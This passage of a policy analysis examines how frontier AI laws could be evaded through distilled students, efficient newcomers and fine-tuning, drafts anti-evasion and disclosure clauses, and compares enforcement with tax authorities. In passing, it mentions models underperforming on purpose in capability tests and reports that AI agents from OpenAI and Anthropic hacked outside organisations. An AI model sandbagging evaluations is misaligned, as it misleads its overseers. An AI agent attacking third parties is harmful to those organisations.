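| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 97.3% | 94.3% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 72.6% | 91% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 62.1% | 87% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9% | 57.2% | 87% |

If "similar" meant at least 90 percent of the teacher's score, this student would be similar in mathematics but not in science or programming. None of these tests measures help with a weapon or a cyberattack, the risks the state laws address. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size by reinforcement learning without a teacher, and it scored only 47 percent on AIME. Most of the student's advantage on that test probably came from the teacher's examples.

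In case 5, one company trained both models, so a regulator could use its records to prove that one was derived from the other. An outside distiller's records may be abroad or incomplete, so the regulator might need evidence from the models' behaviour. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compared the outputs of more than 600 models to see which were more alike than unrelated models would be. Their test only required sending prompts to the models. When it flagged one model as derived from another, it was right 90 to 95 percent of the time, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models.

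Those error rates apply to models with at most 4 billion parameters that were derived by fine-tuning or similar changes, starting from the original model's weights. A distilled student may start from different weights, so it has less in common with its teacher. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to identify a student's teacher from a known list of candidates. Shared word sequences were unreliable evidence, but students tended to copy their teachers' grammatical patterns.

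Even a fairly accurate test can mislead a regulator that uses it widely. In a hypothetical example, a test detects 85 percent of derived models and wrongly flags 5 percent of independent ones. If a regulator runs it on 100 models, 10 of which are derived, it will on average flag 8.5 models correctly and 4.5 wrongly, so about a third of the flags will be mistaken. A flag would therefore justify a demand for training records, but not a penalty.

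Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, suggests avoiding the question of similarity by adding the teacher's training compute to the student's. In case 5 the total would be 3.4 × 10^26, well over the threshold. This is simple when one company trained both models, but it would cover too many models. Even a tiny student for use on a phone, with very limited capabilities, would have the teacher's 3 × 10^26 operations added to its total. Developers would also need a common method of counting compute, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two published sets of guidelines, one from an industry body and the other a European Commission draft.

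### Airbnb and other companies that fine-tune

A derivation clause also has to deal with companies that modify someone else's model. Curl points out that Airbnb uses Qwen extensively. SB 53 counts compute from the original training run as well as later fine-tuning, so if Airbnb fine-tuned a large enough Qwen model for customer service, it might become a large frontier developer. Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor the state could easily tell whether this had happened. But if the law ignored the original run, companies such as Cursor and Harvey, which build coding and legal tools, could fine-tune open models and offer nearly the best capabilities available with little oversight.

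The statutory wording gives Airbnb a fairly good defence. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which uses the same definitions as California, includes the original training run in its definition of a frontier *model*. But it defines a frontier *developer* as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and Airbnb would have used only the computing power needed for fine-tuning.

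That reading creates another gap. Suppose one company releases an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company trains it further with another 2 × 10^25. The result is a frontier model at 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer, so nobody owes the duties.

Curl would count all the compute but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. He would leave this to California's Department of Technology. However, the department can only recommend changes to the legislature, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

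The EU instead looks at how much compute the modifier used. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. If the company cannot know or estimate the original training compute and the original model has systemic risk, the limit is one third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. By the same cost estimate, that much compute costs about $3.3 million. Fine-tuning a model to answer questions about holiday bookings should cost much less, so Airbnb would not become the provider.

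SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, had a similar rule. One version set the limit at 25 percent of the original compute and required the original developer to give others enough information to tell whether they had crossed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) identified a serious weakness in a later version, which had a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations, because far less fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour. OpenAI had said that changes could begin after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens (pieces of text). Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many. A compute limit is a reasonable way to decide which developer did most of the work, but it cannot show whether a modification made the model dangerous.

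### California's performance clause

The May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models that developers could reasonably expect to have "similar or greater performance". The comparison was with a model that 10^26 operations would have produced in 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee referred to performance on "commonly used benchmarks", meaning standard sets of test questions, when it described an earlier version.

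Because the comparison was fixed in 2024, the clause would have covered cheaper models each year. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations in mid-2024 would take about 10^25 operations by the end of 2026 and 10^24 by mid-2029. Even if the price of compute stayed the same, the cost would fall from $100 million to $1 million over those five years.

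MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, deleted the clause in June 2024 because critics feared it would eventually cover smaller models. He also added a requirement that a covered model's training compute cost more than $100 million. Wiener said that the bill would focus on the largest developers while "leaving startups free to innovate without any new burdens".

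*SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a commentary on the amendments, objects that the bill had already dealt with harmless models by letting a developer claim an exemption if it showed that its model was no more capable than others without hazardous capabilities. It also argues that the amendment reversed the bill's direction, because $100 million buys more operations as computing gets cheaper, so the law would have covered fewer models of a given strength each year. Cases 5 and 6 illustrate the objection, since their models cost $40 million and $80 million and both fall below the new cost limit.

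The Assembly committee accepted that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of causing critical harm, and thought that models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. Its solution was to let a new state agency revise the compute threshold starting in 2027, but the agency could not have changed the $100 million limit.

The May draft would probably have covered both cases. At the nine-month rate, the student's 4 × 10^25 operations in late 2026 are equivalent to about 4 × 10^26 in mid-2024, and the newcomer's to about 8 × 10^26. But that rate is an average across the field, and the law would have required a finding about a particular model.

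### What a benchmark can prove

DeepSeek's figures show how uncertain such a finding would be. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and the student scored 9.4 points below the teacher. Treating those questions as a random sample of all the questions one might ask, the standard error of the gap is:

√(0.715 × 0.285 / 198 + 0.621 × 0.379 / 198) ≈ 0.047

The 95 percent margin of error is about 9.2 points, and the gap is barely large enough to detect. On AIME, which has 30 questions, the gap is 7.2 points and the margin is about 21. Comparing the two models' answers question by question would narrow these margins, though probably not enough to settle a close case on 30 questions.

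If a test finds no clear difference between two models, they may be equivalent, or the test may be too short to detect a difference. A clause that treated "no significant difference" as proof of equivalence would therefore cover more models the worse the test was. The clause should instead require the regulator to choose an acceptable difference in advance and show that the true difference is within it. If both models score 70 percent and the acceptable difference is 5 points, showing this takes about 450 questions at the usual 5 percent error rate.

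Composite indices, which combine many benchmarks into one number, reduce this kind of error because they use more questions. But they make it harder to see what a model can do. Suppose one model scores 90 in literature and 30 in virology, and another scores 30 in literature and 90 in virology. Their averages are equal, although only the second might help someone make a biological weapon. An index is useful for deciding which models to examine, but a legal finding needs results on the capabilities that matter for the law's purpose. Those results must come from tests in which the model had a realistic amount of inference compute and the developer had no chance to make it underperform.

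It is also easier to show that a model exceeds a fixed level than that it equals another model, because only one model has to be measured. The other model may belong to a competitor that will not cooperate.

### Designation in the EU

Article 51 of the EU AI Act treats a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Erben and colleagues explain as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training with more than 10^25 operations only creates a presumption. Under Article 52, the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII:

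- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous it is and what tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users; and
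- the number of registered end users.

The Commission can therefore designate a model without relying on any single score. If a provider refused to disclose its training compute, the Commission could use the model's cost, test results and number of customers. But the Annex gives the criteria no weights, so a provider cannot predict the result. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months if it has new and detailed reasons.

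A comparison with "the most advanced models" also changes as the field advances, unlike SB 1047's comparison with 2024 performance. This keeps the number of covered models manageable. But a model that could help with a cyberattack in 2026 can still do so in 2028, when it may no longer be among the most advanced.

The European Commission does not need to designate the models in cases 5 and 6, because both exceed 10^25 operations and the presumption applies. If each had taken a tenth of the compute, designation would be the only way to cover them, with or without a teacher. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model below 10^25, so it is unknown how much evidence it would need or how long the process would take.

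American legislators have been more reluctant to let officials widen a law's coverage. New York's new oversight office has broad power to make rules, and Morrison Foerster notes that it can require additional reports. But the statute defines a frontier model, so the office probably could not extend the law to the newcomer, with its 8 × 10^25 operations. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The legislature replaced that power with recommendations from the Department of Technology and excluded models below the compute threshold. Gluck points out that the final law only encourages developers to report safety incidents involving smaller models.

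The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, goes further in the same direction. It uses the 10^26 threshold and would let a Commerce Department official raise it but not lower it. The official would have to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, although those gains are usually a reason to lower the threshold. The bill would also prevent states from imposing their own duties in this area, so it might override a state clause on equivalent models.

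The bill contains a procedure that would suit designation. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to make a written finding and normally give the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer could then ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. But this power covers only models above 10^26 operations, so the Secretary could not use it against the newcomer's model, however dangerous it was.

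### The argument over the newcomer

The case for covering the newcomer is that developers whose models pose the same risk should have the same duties. A cyberattack does no less harm because the model behind it took little compute to train. Legislators chose compute as a proxy for capability, and the newcomer's model has the capability without the compute. An exemption would also give the newcomer an advantage over a rival that has to report incidents and publish its safety work, and more developers would gain that advantage as training methods improved.

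The main reply is that a developer can calculate a planned run's compute before training starts, but cannot know the model's abilities until training ends. Some abilities appear suddenly, as arithmetic did in GPT-3. Erben and colleagues prefer compute partly for this reason, and judge the alternatives worse overall. If a law based duties on the final result, an efficient developer could not plan for them.

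Uncertainty during training about a model's capability was a serious objection to SB 1047, which required a developer to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down before training it. The objection is weaker against the present state laws, because most duties of a developer with less than $500 million in revenue begin when it releases a model. By then the developer can test the model. Uncertainty during training is a good reason to start the duties later, but it doesn't justify a permanent exemption.

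A more practical difficulty is that every developer somewhat below the threshold would have to test its model to find out whether the law applied. Many companies would pay for tests so that the state could identify a few strong models. It would be fairer to require the authority to identify an independent model before imposing duties on its developer. The developer in case 5 does not need this protection, because it already has a covered teacher, knows that the student learned from it, and can rerun the teacher's tests on the student at little cost.

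Both models should therefore end up with the same duties, but the burden of proof should differ. The student should count as a frontier model from the start unless its developer shows that it is too weak, while the newcomer's model should count only once the authority shows that it is strong enough.

### Wording and verdicts

A clause on these lines could read:

> (1) A separate model also counts as a frontier model if:
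>
> (a) a substantial part of its training used outputs, scores or internal data that its developer obtained from a frontier model, directly or through other models; and
>
> (b) the developer trained that frontier model, or could reasonably have found out that it was one.
>
> (2) Subsection (1) does not apply merely because:
>
> (a) the developer trained on public material that happened to include a frontier model's output; or
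>
> (b) a frontier model helped to write the training software.
>
> (3) Subsection (1) does not apply if the developer shows that the model is below the reference level for every capability relevant to the risks this Act covers.
>
> (4) The authority must set a reference level for each such capability at the lowest point where a model could materially contribute to those risks. It must publish the levels, its test methods and their margins of error, and review them every year.
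>
> (5) The authority may designate any other model as a frontier model if it shows that the model has reached a reference level.
>
> (6) Before designating a model, the authority must give the developer its evidence and 30 days to reply. The developer then has 60 days to perform its duties and owes no penalty for not performing them earlier. It may ask for a review after six months.
>
> (7) The developer of a model covered by this section is a frontier developer.
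>
> (8) A person who modifies another developer's frontier model is the developer of the modified version only if that person:
>
> (a) used more than one third of the original training compute; or
>
> (b) brought the model up to a reference level that it had not reached before.
>
> (9) A frontier developer that lets others modify its model must tell them, on request, how much compute its training took.

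Subsection (1) closes the main gaps in the RAISE clause by covering student models of any size, reinforcement learning in which the teacher model grades answers, and a student's own students. Subsection (7) drops the requirement that an outside distiller have spent $100 million. A distiller can often find out whether its teacher is a frontier model, because the state laws require a transparency report when a developer releases one.

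| Clause | Distilled student (case 5) | Efficient newcomer (case 6) | What somebody has to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE distillation clause | Covered | Not covered | Whether teacher and student are similar |
| Adding the teacher's compute | Covered | Not covered | Both models' training compute |
| SB 1047, May 2024 draft | Probably covered | Probably covered | Expected performance against a 2024 model |
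| EU-style designation | Covered if named | Covered if named | The Annex XIII criteria |
| Clause above | Covered unless its developer shows it is too weak | Covered once the authority shows it is strong enough | Specific capabilities against published levels |

The burden of proof decides close cases. Suppose the reference level on a test of cyberattack skills is 60 points and the margin of error is 5. The student scores 57 and remains covered because its true ability could be above 60. The newcomer's model scores 62, but the authority cannot designate it because its true ability could be below 60. The clause then covers the weaker model but not the stronger one. This awkward result affects only models close to the reference level, and the authority can reduce the problem by using a longer test.

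Airbnb would not become a developer under the clause by fine-tuning Qwen for customer service, because it would use far less than a third of the original compute and would not make the model better at anything dangerous. A company that fine-tuned an open model on virology data and brought it up to a reference level would become a developer, however little compute it used. Such a company could still be hard to detect, because a small fine-tuning run needs no large data centre and leaves few outward signs.

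## Estimating what enforcement would demand

To apply any of the clauses drafted so far, an authority has to learn that an arrangement exists, obtain the records, and prove purpose, control or equivalence. It then has to defend its finding in court. Almost no authority has done this yet under an AI law. Tax authorities do it routinely, and their figures give a rough idea of how many people and years it takes.

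### Finding an arrangement and its records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, has a directorate for about 2,000 of the country's largest business groups. The National Audit Office's *Taxing large businesses* (2026) puts the directorate's staff at about 2,500 and their pay at £166 million a year. With the same ratio of staff to businesses, an AI authority that watched 40 developers would need 50 people, whose pay would total about £3.3 million a year at HMRC's rates. It would probably have to pay more, because engineers who can audit a training run earn more than most tax inspectors. HMRC also starts from tax returns and audited accounts, which AI models don't have.

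In 2024–25, a third of HMRC's new enquiries into large businesses began with a disclosure by the business, and 19 percent came from regular reviews of each group. Automated screening is the main source of cases among other taxpayers, but it usually works less well on complex groups. An American AI authority would have neither disclosures nor regular reviews for a developer that considers itself below the threshold of 10^26 operations, because such a developer files nothing.

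The EU is better placed because most providers must record the compute they used in their technical documentation, even below 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can demand that documentation.

Large businesses told the National Audit Office that HMRC often asks for information without a clear idea of how it will help. An AI authority could easily ask for training logs in the same way. It would do better to ask for the plan for the training run and its revisions, the bookings of computing time, the contracts that funded the run, and a list of the models whose outputs went into it. Outsiders also have records of some of this, such as a cloud supplier's bill for the run.

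### How often authorities use a general standard

The advisory panel for the UK's general anti-abuse rule gave its first opinion in August 2017, four years after the rule took effect (ICAS, *Dirty dozen*). It had given four opinions by that December (Tax Journal, *GAAR advisory panel publishes new opinions*, 2017). There were 19 published opinions by June 2022, at least 80 percent of them on contrived employment schemes (Tax Adviser, *Management of taxes*, 2022). The panel gave an opinion on inheritance tax in January 2026, and Taxation (2026) reported further opinions in September on workers paid through umbrella companies.

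That makes at least 22 published opinions in thirteen years. The total, including unpublished opinions, may be higher, because HMRC's *Tax avoidance* (2017) explains that HMRC publishes an opinion only if it can hide the taxpayer's identity. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinions* reports that at least one opinion dealt with when an arrangement may not be abusive. The rule also affects more cases than the small number of opinions suggests, since one opinion on a mass-marketed scheme can guide hundreds of cases. But an opinion on an AI developer's arrangement would usually settle only that developer's case.

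The IRS does not appear to publish how often it asserts the economic substance penalty. *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* (Preng, Webber and Vasquez, 2026) describes the IRS as restrained until 2022 and aggressive since. *Longstanding Questions on Economic Substance Penalties Resurface Amidst Rising Tide of Cases* (Hani and Tebbs, 2024) reports that the IRS had relaxed the internal safeguards limiting when examiners could raise the doctrine.

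The nearest available figure covers all accuracy penalties. Current Federal Tax Developments describes an official audit of cases from 2015 to 2017 in which the IRS assessed at least $10,000 of extra tax. The IRS imposed an accuracy penalty in 25 percent of the small-business cases but only 6 percent of the large-business ones. Large companies may make fewer careless mistakes, but they can also afford to contest a penalty, as can frontier developers.

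### Eight years to a judgment

HMRC's enquiries into large businesses took 17 months on average in 2024–25. The 7 percent that went to litigation took 97 months. A parliamentary committee called such delays "far too long", according to ICAEW's *HMRC should consider making better use of its powers say MPs*. American cases can be similarly slow. Liberty Global completed Project Soy in December 2018, and the Tenth Circuit refused a rehearing 92 months later.

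If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given result every nine months, that compute will halve almost eleven times in 97 months. A result that took 10^26 operations at the start would then take about 6 × 10^22, and nobody would still be using the model in dispute. A judgment at that point would clarify the law for later cases but would not address the risk that prompted this one.

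HMRC usually wins when it litigates. The National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance* (2012) found that HMRC had won 51 of the 60 avoidance cases that courts had decided since April 2010. Ross Martin's *HMRC v tax avoidance litigation league table* counts 31 HMRC wins on the substance of avoidance schemes in 2024–25. HMRC chooses which cases to fight, so these results don't show that most of its suspicions are correct.

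Delay rewards tax avoidance, because the taxpayer can keep the disputed money until the case ends. Britain now lets HMRC demand the tax before then from users of a disclosed scheme. An AI statute could similarly require a developer to perform its duties while it appeals. Filing a transparency report during an appeal would be a small burden, and the report could stay confidential until the appeal ends to protect trade secrets.

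Tax authorities also have a financial reason to persist. HMRC estimates that its large-business directorate brings in £95 for every £1 of staff pay. In California, an AI authority would recover at most $1 million for a violation, even after eight years in court, so it could not justify its budget by what it collected.

### Whether mandatory disclosure worked

In 2004 the UK tried to find tax avoidance faster with the Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) regime. A promoter who sells a scheme must describe it to HMRC if it has certain listed features, called hallmarks, and a tax advantage is one of its main expected benefits. HMRC gives the scheme a number, which each user must put on a tax return. A company that designs a scheme for its own use must disclose it, and if legal privilege prevents a lawyer from disclosing a scheme, the client must do so.

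DOTAS gave HMRC early warning of avoidance schemes. Promoters disclosed 2,289 schemes in the first eight years, and Parliament made 93 changes to tax law to counter avoidance, though some of those changes might have happened anyway. On 5 March 2012, for example, a promoter disclosed a scheme for creating artificial property losses, and ministers announced a change in the law eight days later. In a 2009 evaluation, HMRC estimated that disclosure brought in between £225 million and £650 million a year.

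The disclosure rules were much less effective against people determined to hide. Between September 2007 and late 2012, HMRC opened 365 enquiries into possible failures to disclose and found no breach in most of them. Since 2004 it had obtained only 11 penalties against promoters, of £5,000 each. Promoters usually had a legal opinion that their scheme fell outside the rules, which counted as a reasonable excuse. In 2007, up to 40 percent of users left the scheme number off their tax returns.

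Disclosures averaged about 430 a year in the first four years and 140 in the next four. Fewer people may have been designing schemes, or fewer may have been disclosing them. The National Audit Office found no evidence that people were using schemes less, although large accountancy firms had mostly left the market to small specialists. HMRC's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025) estimates that the tax lost to schemes marketed to individuals had fallen from £1.5 billion in 2005–06 to £0.5 billion a year by 2025. Court rulings and tougher penalties probably also contributed to the fall.

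HMRC treated the continuing decline in disclosures as a reason for stronger sanctions. It had already used a 2021 law to force 48 schemes onto the register, and it proposed making failure to disclose a crime. Since March 2026 it has been able to impose disclosure penalties directly (Bloomberg Tax, *UK Tax Authority Issues Guidance on Avoidance Scheme Penalties*, 2026).

The United States has a similar system of "reportable transactions", which taxpayers and their advisers must disclose. These include "listed transactions", which are transactions the IRS has identified as tax avoidance, and anything substantially similar. A company that fails to disclose a listed transaction can owe a penalty of up to $200,000. The evidence on how well the system works is poor. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the IRS lacked complete information on why its investigations of promoters often closed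 without penalties or injunctions. The IRS also could not tell how much it had collected of the extra tax it recommended after examining suspected schemes.

### Lists that the IRS issued without public comment

The IRS often added transactions to its list by publishing a notice, without first inviting public comment. In *Mann Construction v. United States* (2022), the Sixth Circuit set aside a 2007 notice on trusts that held life insurance. The notice created a new duty backed by penalties, so the Administrative Procedure Act required the IRS to invite public comment before issuing it.

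Later that year the Tax Court reached the same result in *Green Valley Investors*, which concerned a notice on deductions for giving up the right to develop land. A federal court in Tennessee also struck down a notice on small insurance companies like Sunil Patel's. After public comment, the IRS reissued both notices as regulations in 2024 and 2025.

An AI authority would have to keep updating the hallmarks it uses to identify suspicious arrangements as training methods changed. If it did so through informal guidance, a developer could escape a penalty without arguing that its arrangement was genuine. The statute should therefore give the authority express power to add hallmarks by regulation, with a short comment period.

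### A disclosure duty for developers

DOTAS suits schemes that promoters sell to thousands of people. AI arrangements will be rare and mostly in-house, so the duty would have to fall on the developer. A clause could read:

An anti-evasion rule could require a developer to notify the authority within 30 days of starting to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, or of arranging for someone else to train it, if any of four conditions is met: another person will be named as the trainer; the developer plans to offer the model with others as a single system, and their combined compute exceeds the compute threshold; a substantial part of the training will use a frontier model's outputs; or another person will pay more than half the cost. The notice would have to state the planned compute and who will train, pay for and control the model, but it would not be an admission that the Act applies.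 The developer would also have to keep the training plan and its revisions, the compute records and the funding contracts for five years. If the developer did not give the notice or keep the records, the authority could presume that the arrangement brings the developer within the Act, unless the developer proved otherwise. A legal opinion that no notice was due would not by itself be a reasonable excuse.

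Cases 2 to 5 would require a notice. The developer in case 1 and the newcomer in case 6 would not have to file one, because neither arrangement has a listed feature. At the estimate of $100 million for 10^26 operations, the duty starts at runs costing about $10 million, so it would not affect most students and academic projects. Most developers that sell in the EU have to calculate their compute anyway.

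The presumption in subsection (4) moves the burden to the company that has the records. This is fair if the presumption only restores duties, but it would be harsh if it also proved fault, since a small company might lose its logs through carelessness. A determined evader may still stay silent, as the worst promoters did, but it would then lose the benefit of the doubt.

Advance rulings would help honest developers more than they would help the authority. The CFTC's 120-day process would be slow for a developer that had already reserved its chips. An AI authority could instead promise that a developer would owe no penalty if it gave full notice and received no objection within 30 days. The IRS announced in 2010 that it would not issue advance rulings on the economic substance doctrine. By 2024 it had issued no regulations on the doctrine either, according to Hani and Tebbs, so taxpayers had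 to rely on their advisers.

Whistleblowers can reveal arrangements that disclosure forms would miss. HMRC received 170,992 reports of suspected non-compliance in 2025–26 but paid informants only £1.388 million. It now offers eligible informants 15 to 30 percent of the extra tax it collects in serious cases. At the same rates, an informant would get at most $300,000 from California's maximum penalty, which is a small reward for an engineer whose career might end as a result of reporting.

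California's whistleblower protection is also poorly suited to exposing avoidance. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), it covers employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The people who know why a company created a foreign subsidiary are more likely to work in finance or the legal department. The protection also applies only at frontier developers, and a company avoiding the law will argue that it isn't one. A general state law protects employees who report a breach, but without an anti-evasion clause there may be no breach to report. A drafter should protect anyone who reports an arrangement they reasonably believe falls under such a clause.

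### The authorities that would do the work

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market, as well as impose fines. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but they also handled research funding and innovation policy. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* warns that the growing number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could overwhelm the Commission.

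*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes requests on 1 September to more than 30 companies about safety, security and copyright. Both may be describing the same round.

The office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations during the summer. It had found the documents they provided voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The published accounts do not mention any inquiry into a model kept below the threshold.

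California's attorney general has weaker enforcement tools. The office can issue subpoenas under its general power to investigate. But the legislature cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the independent audits that would have given investigators a second set of records. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. As of early December 2026, the attorney general does not appear to have sued anyone under the law.

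New York's Department of Financial Services starts its oversight role on 1 January 2027. It already supervises banks and insurers, so its staff should be familiar with questions of ownership and control. Gluck notes that the department must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. Competitors and journalists could then see which developers were missing from the list.

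New York charges those developers for the full cost of the programme. This gives the department a secure budget, but when one developer escapes the charge, the others pay more and have more reason to escape it too. Suppose the department spends $10 million a year and five developers register. Each pays $2 million, including a share of the cost of pursuing companies that did not register. If one escapes the charge, the other four pay $2.5 million each. The state could instead fund avoidance cases from general taxation, or charge the cost to developers that lose them.

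| | EU AI Office | California attorney general | New York Department of Financial Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to get information | Demand documents; test the model | Subpoenas; whistleblower reports | Ownership statements; incident reports; further reports required by rule |
| Power to make rules | The Commission can issue guidelines and change the threshold | None under SB 53 | Yes |
| Source of money | EU budget | State budget | Charges on large frontier developers |
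| Staff for this work | More than 125 in 2025, across all tasks | No public figure apparent | No public figure apparent |
| Proceedings by early December 2026 | Information requests; no reported fine | None apparent | Law not yet in force |

At HMRC's staffing ratio, the AI Office might have enough people to examine a few dozen developers. Neither American authority has shown that it has enough. If a state adopted all the clauses drafted here without hiring engineers, careful companies would obey the law, but others could mostly ignore it.

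### What lawful developers would pay

Thirty percent of the large-business enquiries that HMRC closed in 2024–25 produced no extra tax, and these took twice as long on average as the others. The average across all the enquiries was 17 months, which implies about 26 months for those that produced no extra tax and 13 for the rest. Some of the businesses may have had weak positions that HMRC could not disprove, but many were presumably innocent. An innocent AI developer could similarly spend two years answering questions about a model it had already replaced.

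The expected cost of an enquiry would probably not discourage much efficiency research. If a developer thinks a new training method carries a 10 percent chance of a $3 million enquiry, the expected cost is $300,000, while a method such as model expansion could save $20 million on a $100 million run. Delay and legal uncertainty could do more damage, especially to a small company that needs to tell investors which laws apply to it. An express exemption for more efficient methods, as in the clause on contrived arrangements, would therefore be valuable even if the authority never meant to pursue developers for using them.

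Preng and colleagues advise taxpayers to record their business reasons when they make a transaction and to consult advisers early, although a legal opinion is no defence to the penalty. In the pending case *Harty*, the IRS is seeking the 40 percent penalty for a transaction that used the tax code's default method for reporting a sale paid in instalments. The government can also change its argument late. The law firm Proskauer points out that in *Liberty Global* the government did not raise economic substance until late in the summary judgment process.

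Developers in Europe already have similar doubts. Slaughter and May describes draft Commission guidelines on high-risk systems that assess "split architectures" as a whole to prevent circumvention but do not explain where one system ends and another begins. The guidelines on general-purpose models are clearer about distillation. They exclude the teacher's training compute from the student's total.

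American constitutional law requires fair notice of what a law forbids. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court tolerated more vagueness in business regulation because companies can study the law and ask officials what it means. It also said that laws with civil penalties can be less precise than those with criminal ones, and that requiring proof of knowledge can make a vague rule fairer. An anti-evasion clause would therefore be more likely to survive a vagueness challenge if developers could get advance rulings and if penalties depended on fault.

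*General Electric v. EPA* (1995) shows that a court can uphold a duty without upholding the punishment for breaching it. The Environmental Protection Agency had fined General Electric $25,000 for how it disposed of toxic chemicals. A federal appeals court accepted the agency's reading of its rules but cancelled the fine, because the company could not have known of that reading beforehand.

European courts make a similar distinction under the principle of legal certainty. In *Halifax* (2006), a bank had routed building work through other companies in its group to recover more value-added tax. The EU's Court of Justice held that tax authorities could undo an abusive arrangement and reclaim the tax, but could not impose a penalty without a "clear and unambiguous legal basis". In *SIAT* (2012), the court rejected a Belgian anti-avoidance rule partly because companies could not tell in advance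 when it would apply.

Both legal systems therefore allow a fairly general clause that restores a developer's duties. A clause that imposes fines needs more precise wording, and the draft that reserves penalties for purposeful or reckless conduct partly meets that requirement.

### Ranking the tests

The tests below run from the lightest burden of proof to the heaviest. The test that adds models together comes first because it depends mostly on compute records and the product's design. A capability test needs good benchmarks and expert staff, but an authority with access to the model can produce the evidence itself. The test for contrived arrangements is harder because the authority must compare what two models can do and also determine whether a step was abnormal. The purpose test comes last because the best evidence is often in privileged legal advice.

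| Test | Evidence needed | Who holds it | Likely to cover wrongly | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding models together | Compute records, common plan, product design | Developer, cloud supplier | Separate products behind one chat window | Models that customers combine themselves |
| Derivation from a frontier model | Training data records, supported by provenance tests | Developer, teacher's owner | Weak students whose developers cannot afford the tests | Outside distillers with missing or foreign records |
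| Control of the developer | Contracts, funding, approval of training and release | Developer, funder, auditors | Investors who intervene often for safety reasons | Funders who give instructions informally |
| Capability | Results on relevant tests, with realistic inference | Authority, once it has access | Models that score above their true ability | Models that underperform on purpose, or score too close to the level |
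| Contrived arrangement | Capability, costs and control compared with the direct alternative; normal engineering practice | Developer, contractors, independent engineers | Unusual methods with genuine reasons | Contrived steps that have become common |
| Purpose or recklessness | Emails, legal advice, sequence of decisions | Developer and its lawyers | Candid developers who recorded the law's effect among other reasons | Careful developers who wrote nothing down |
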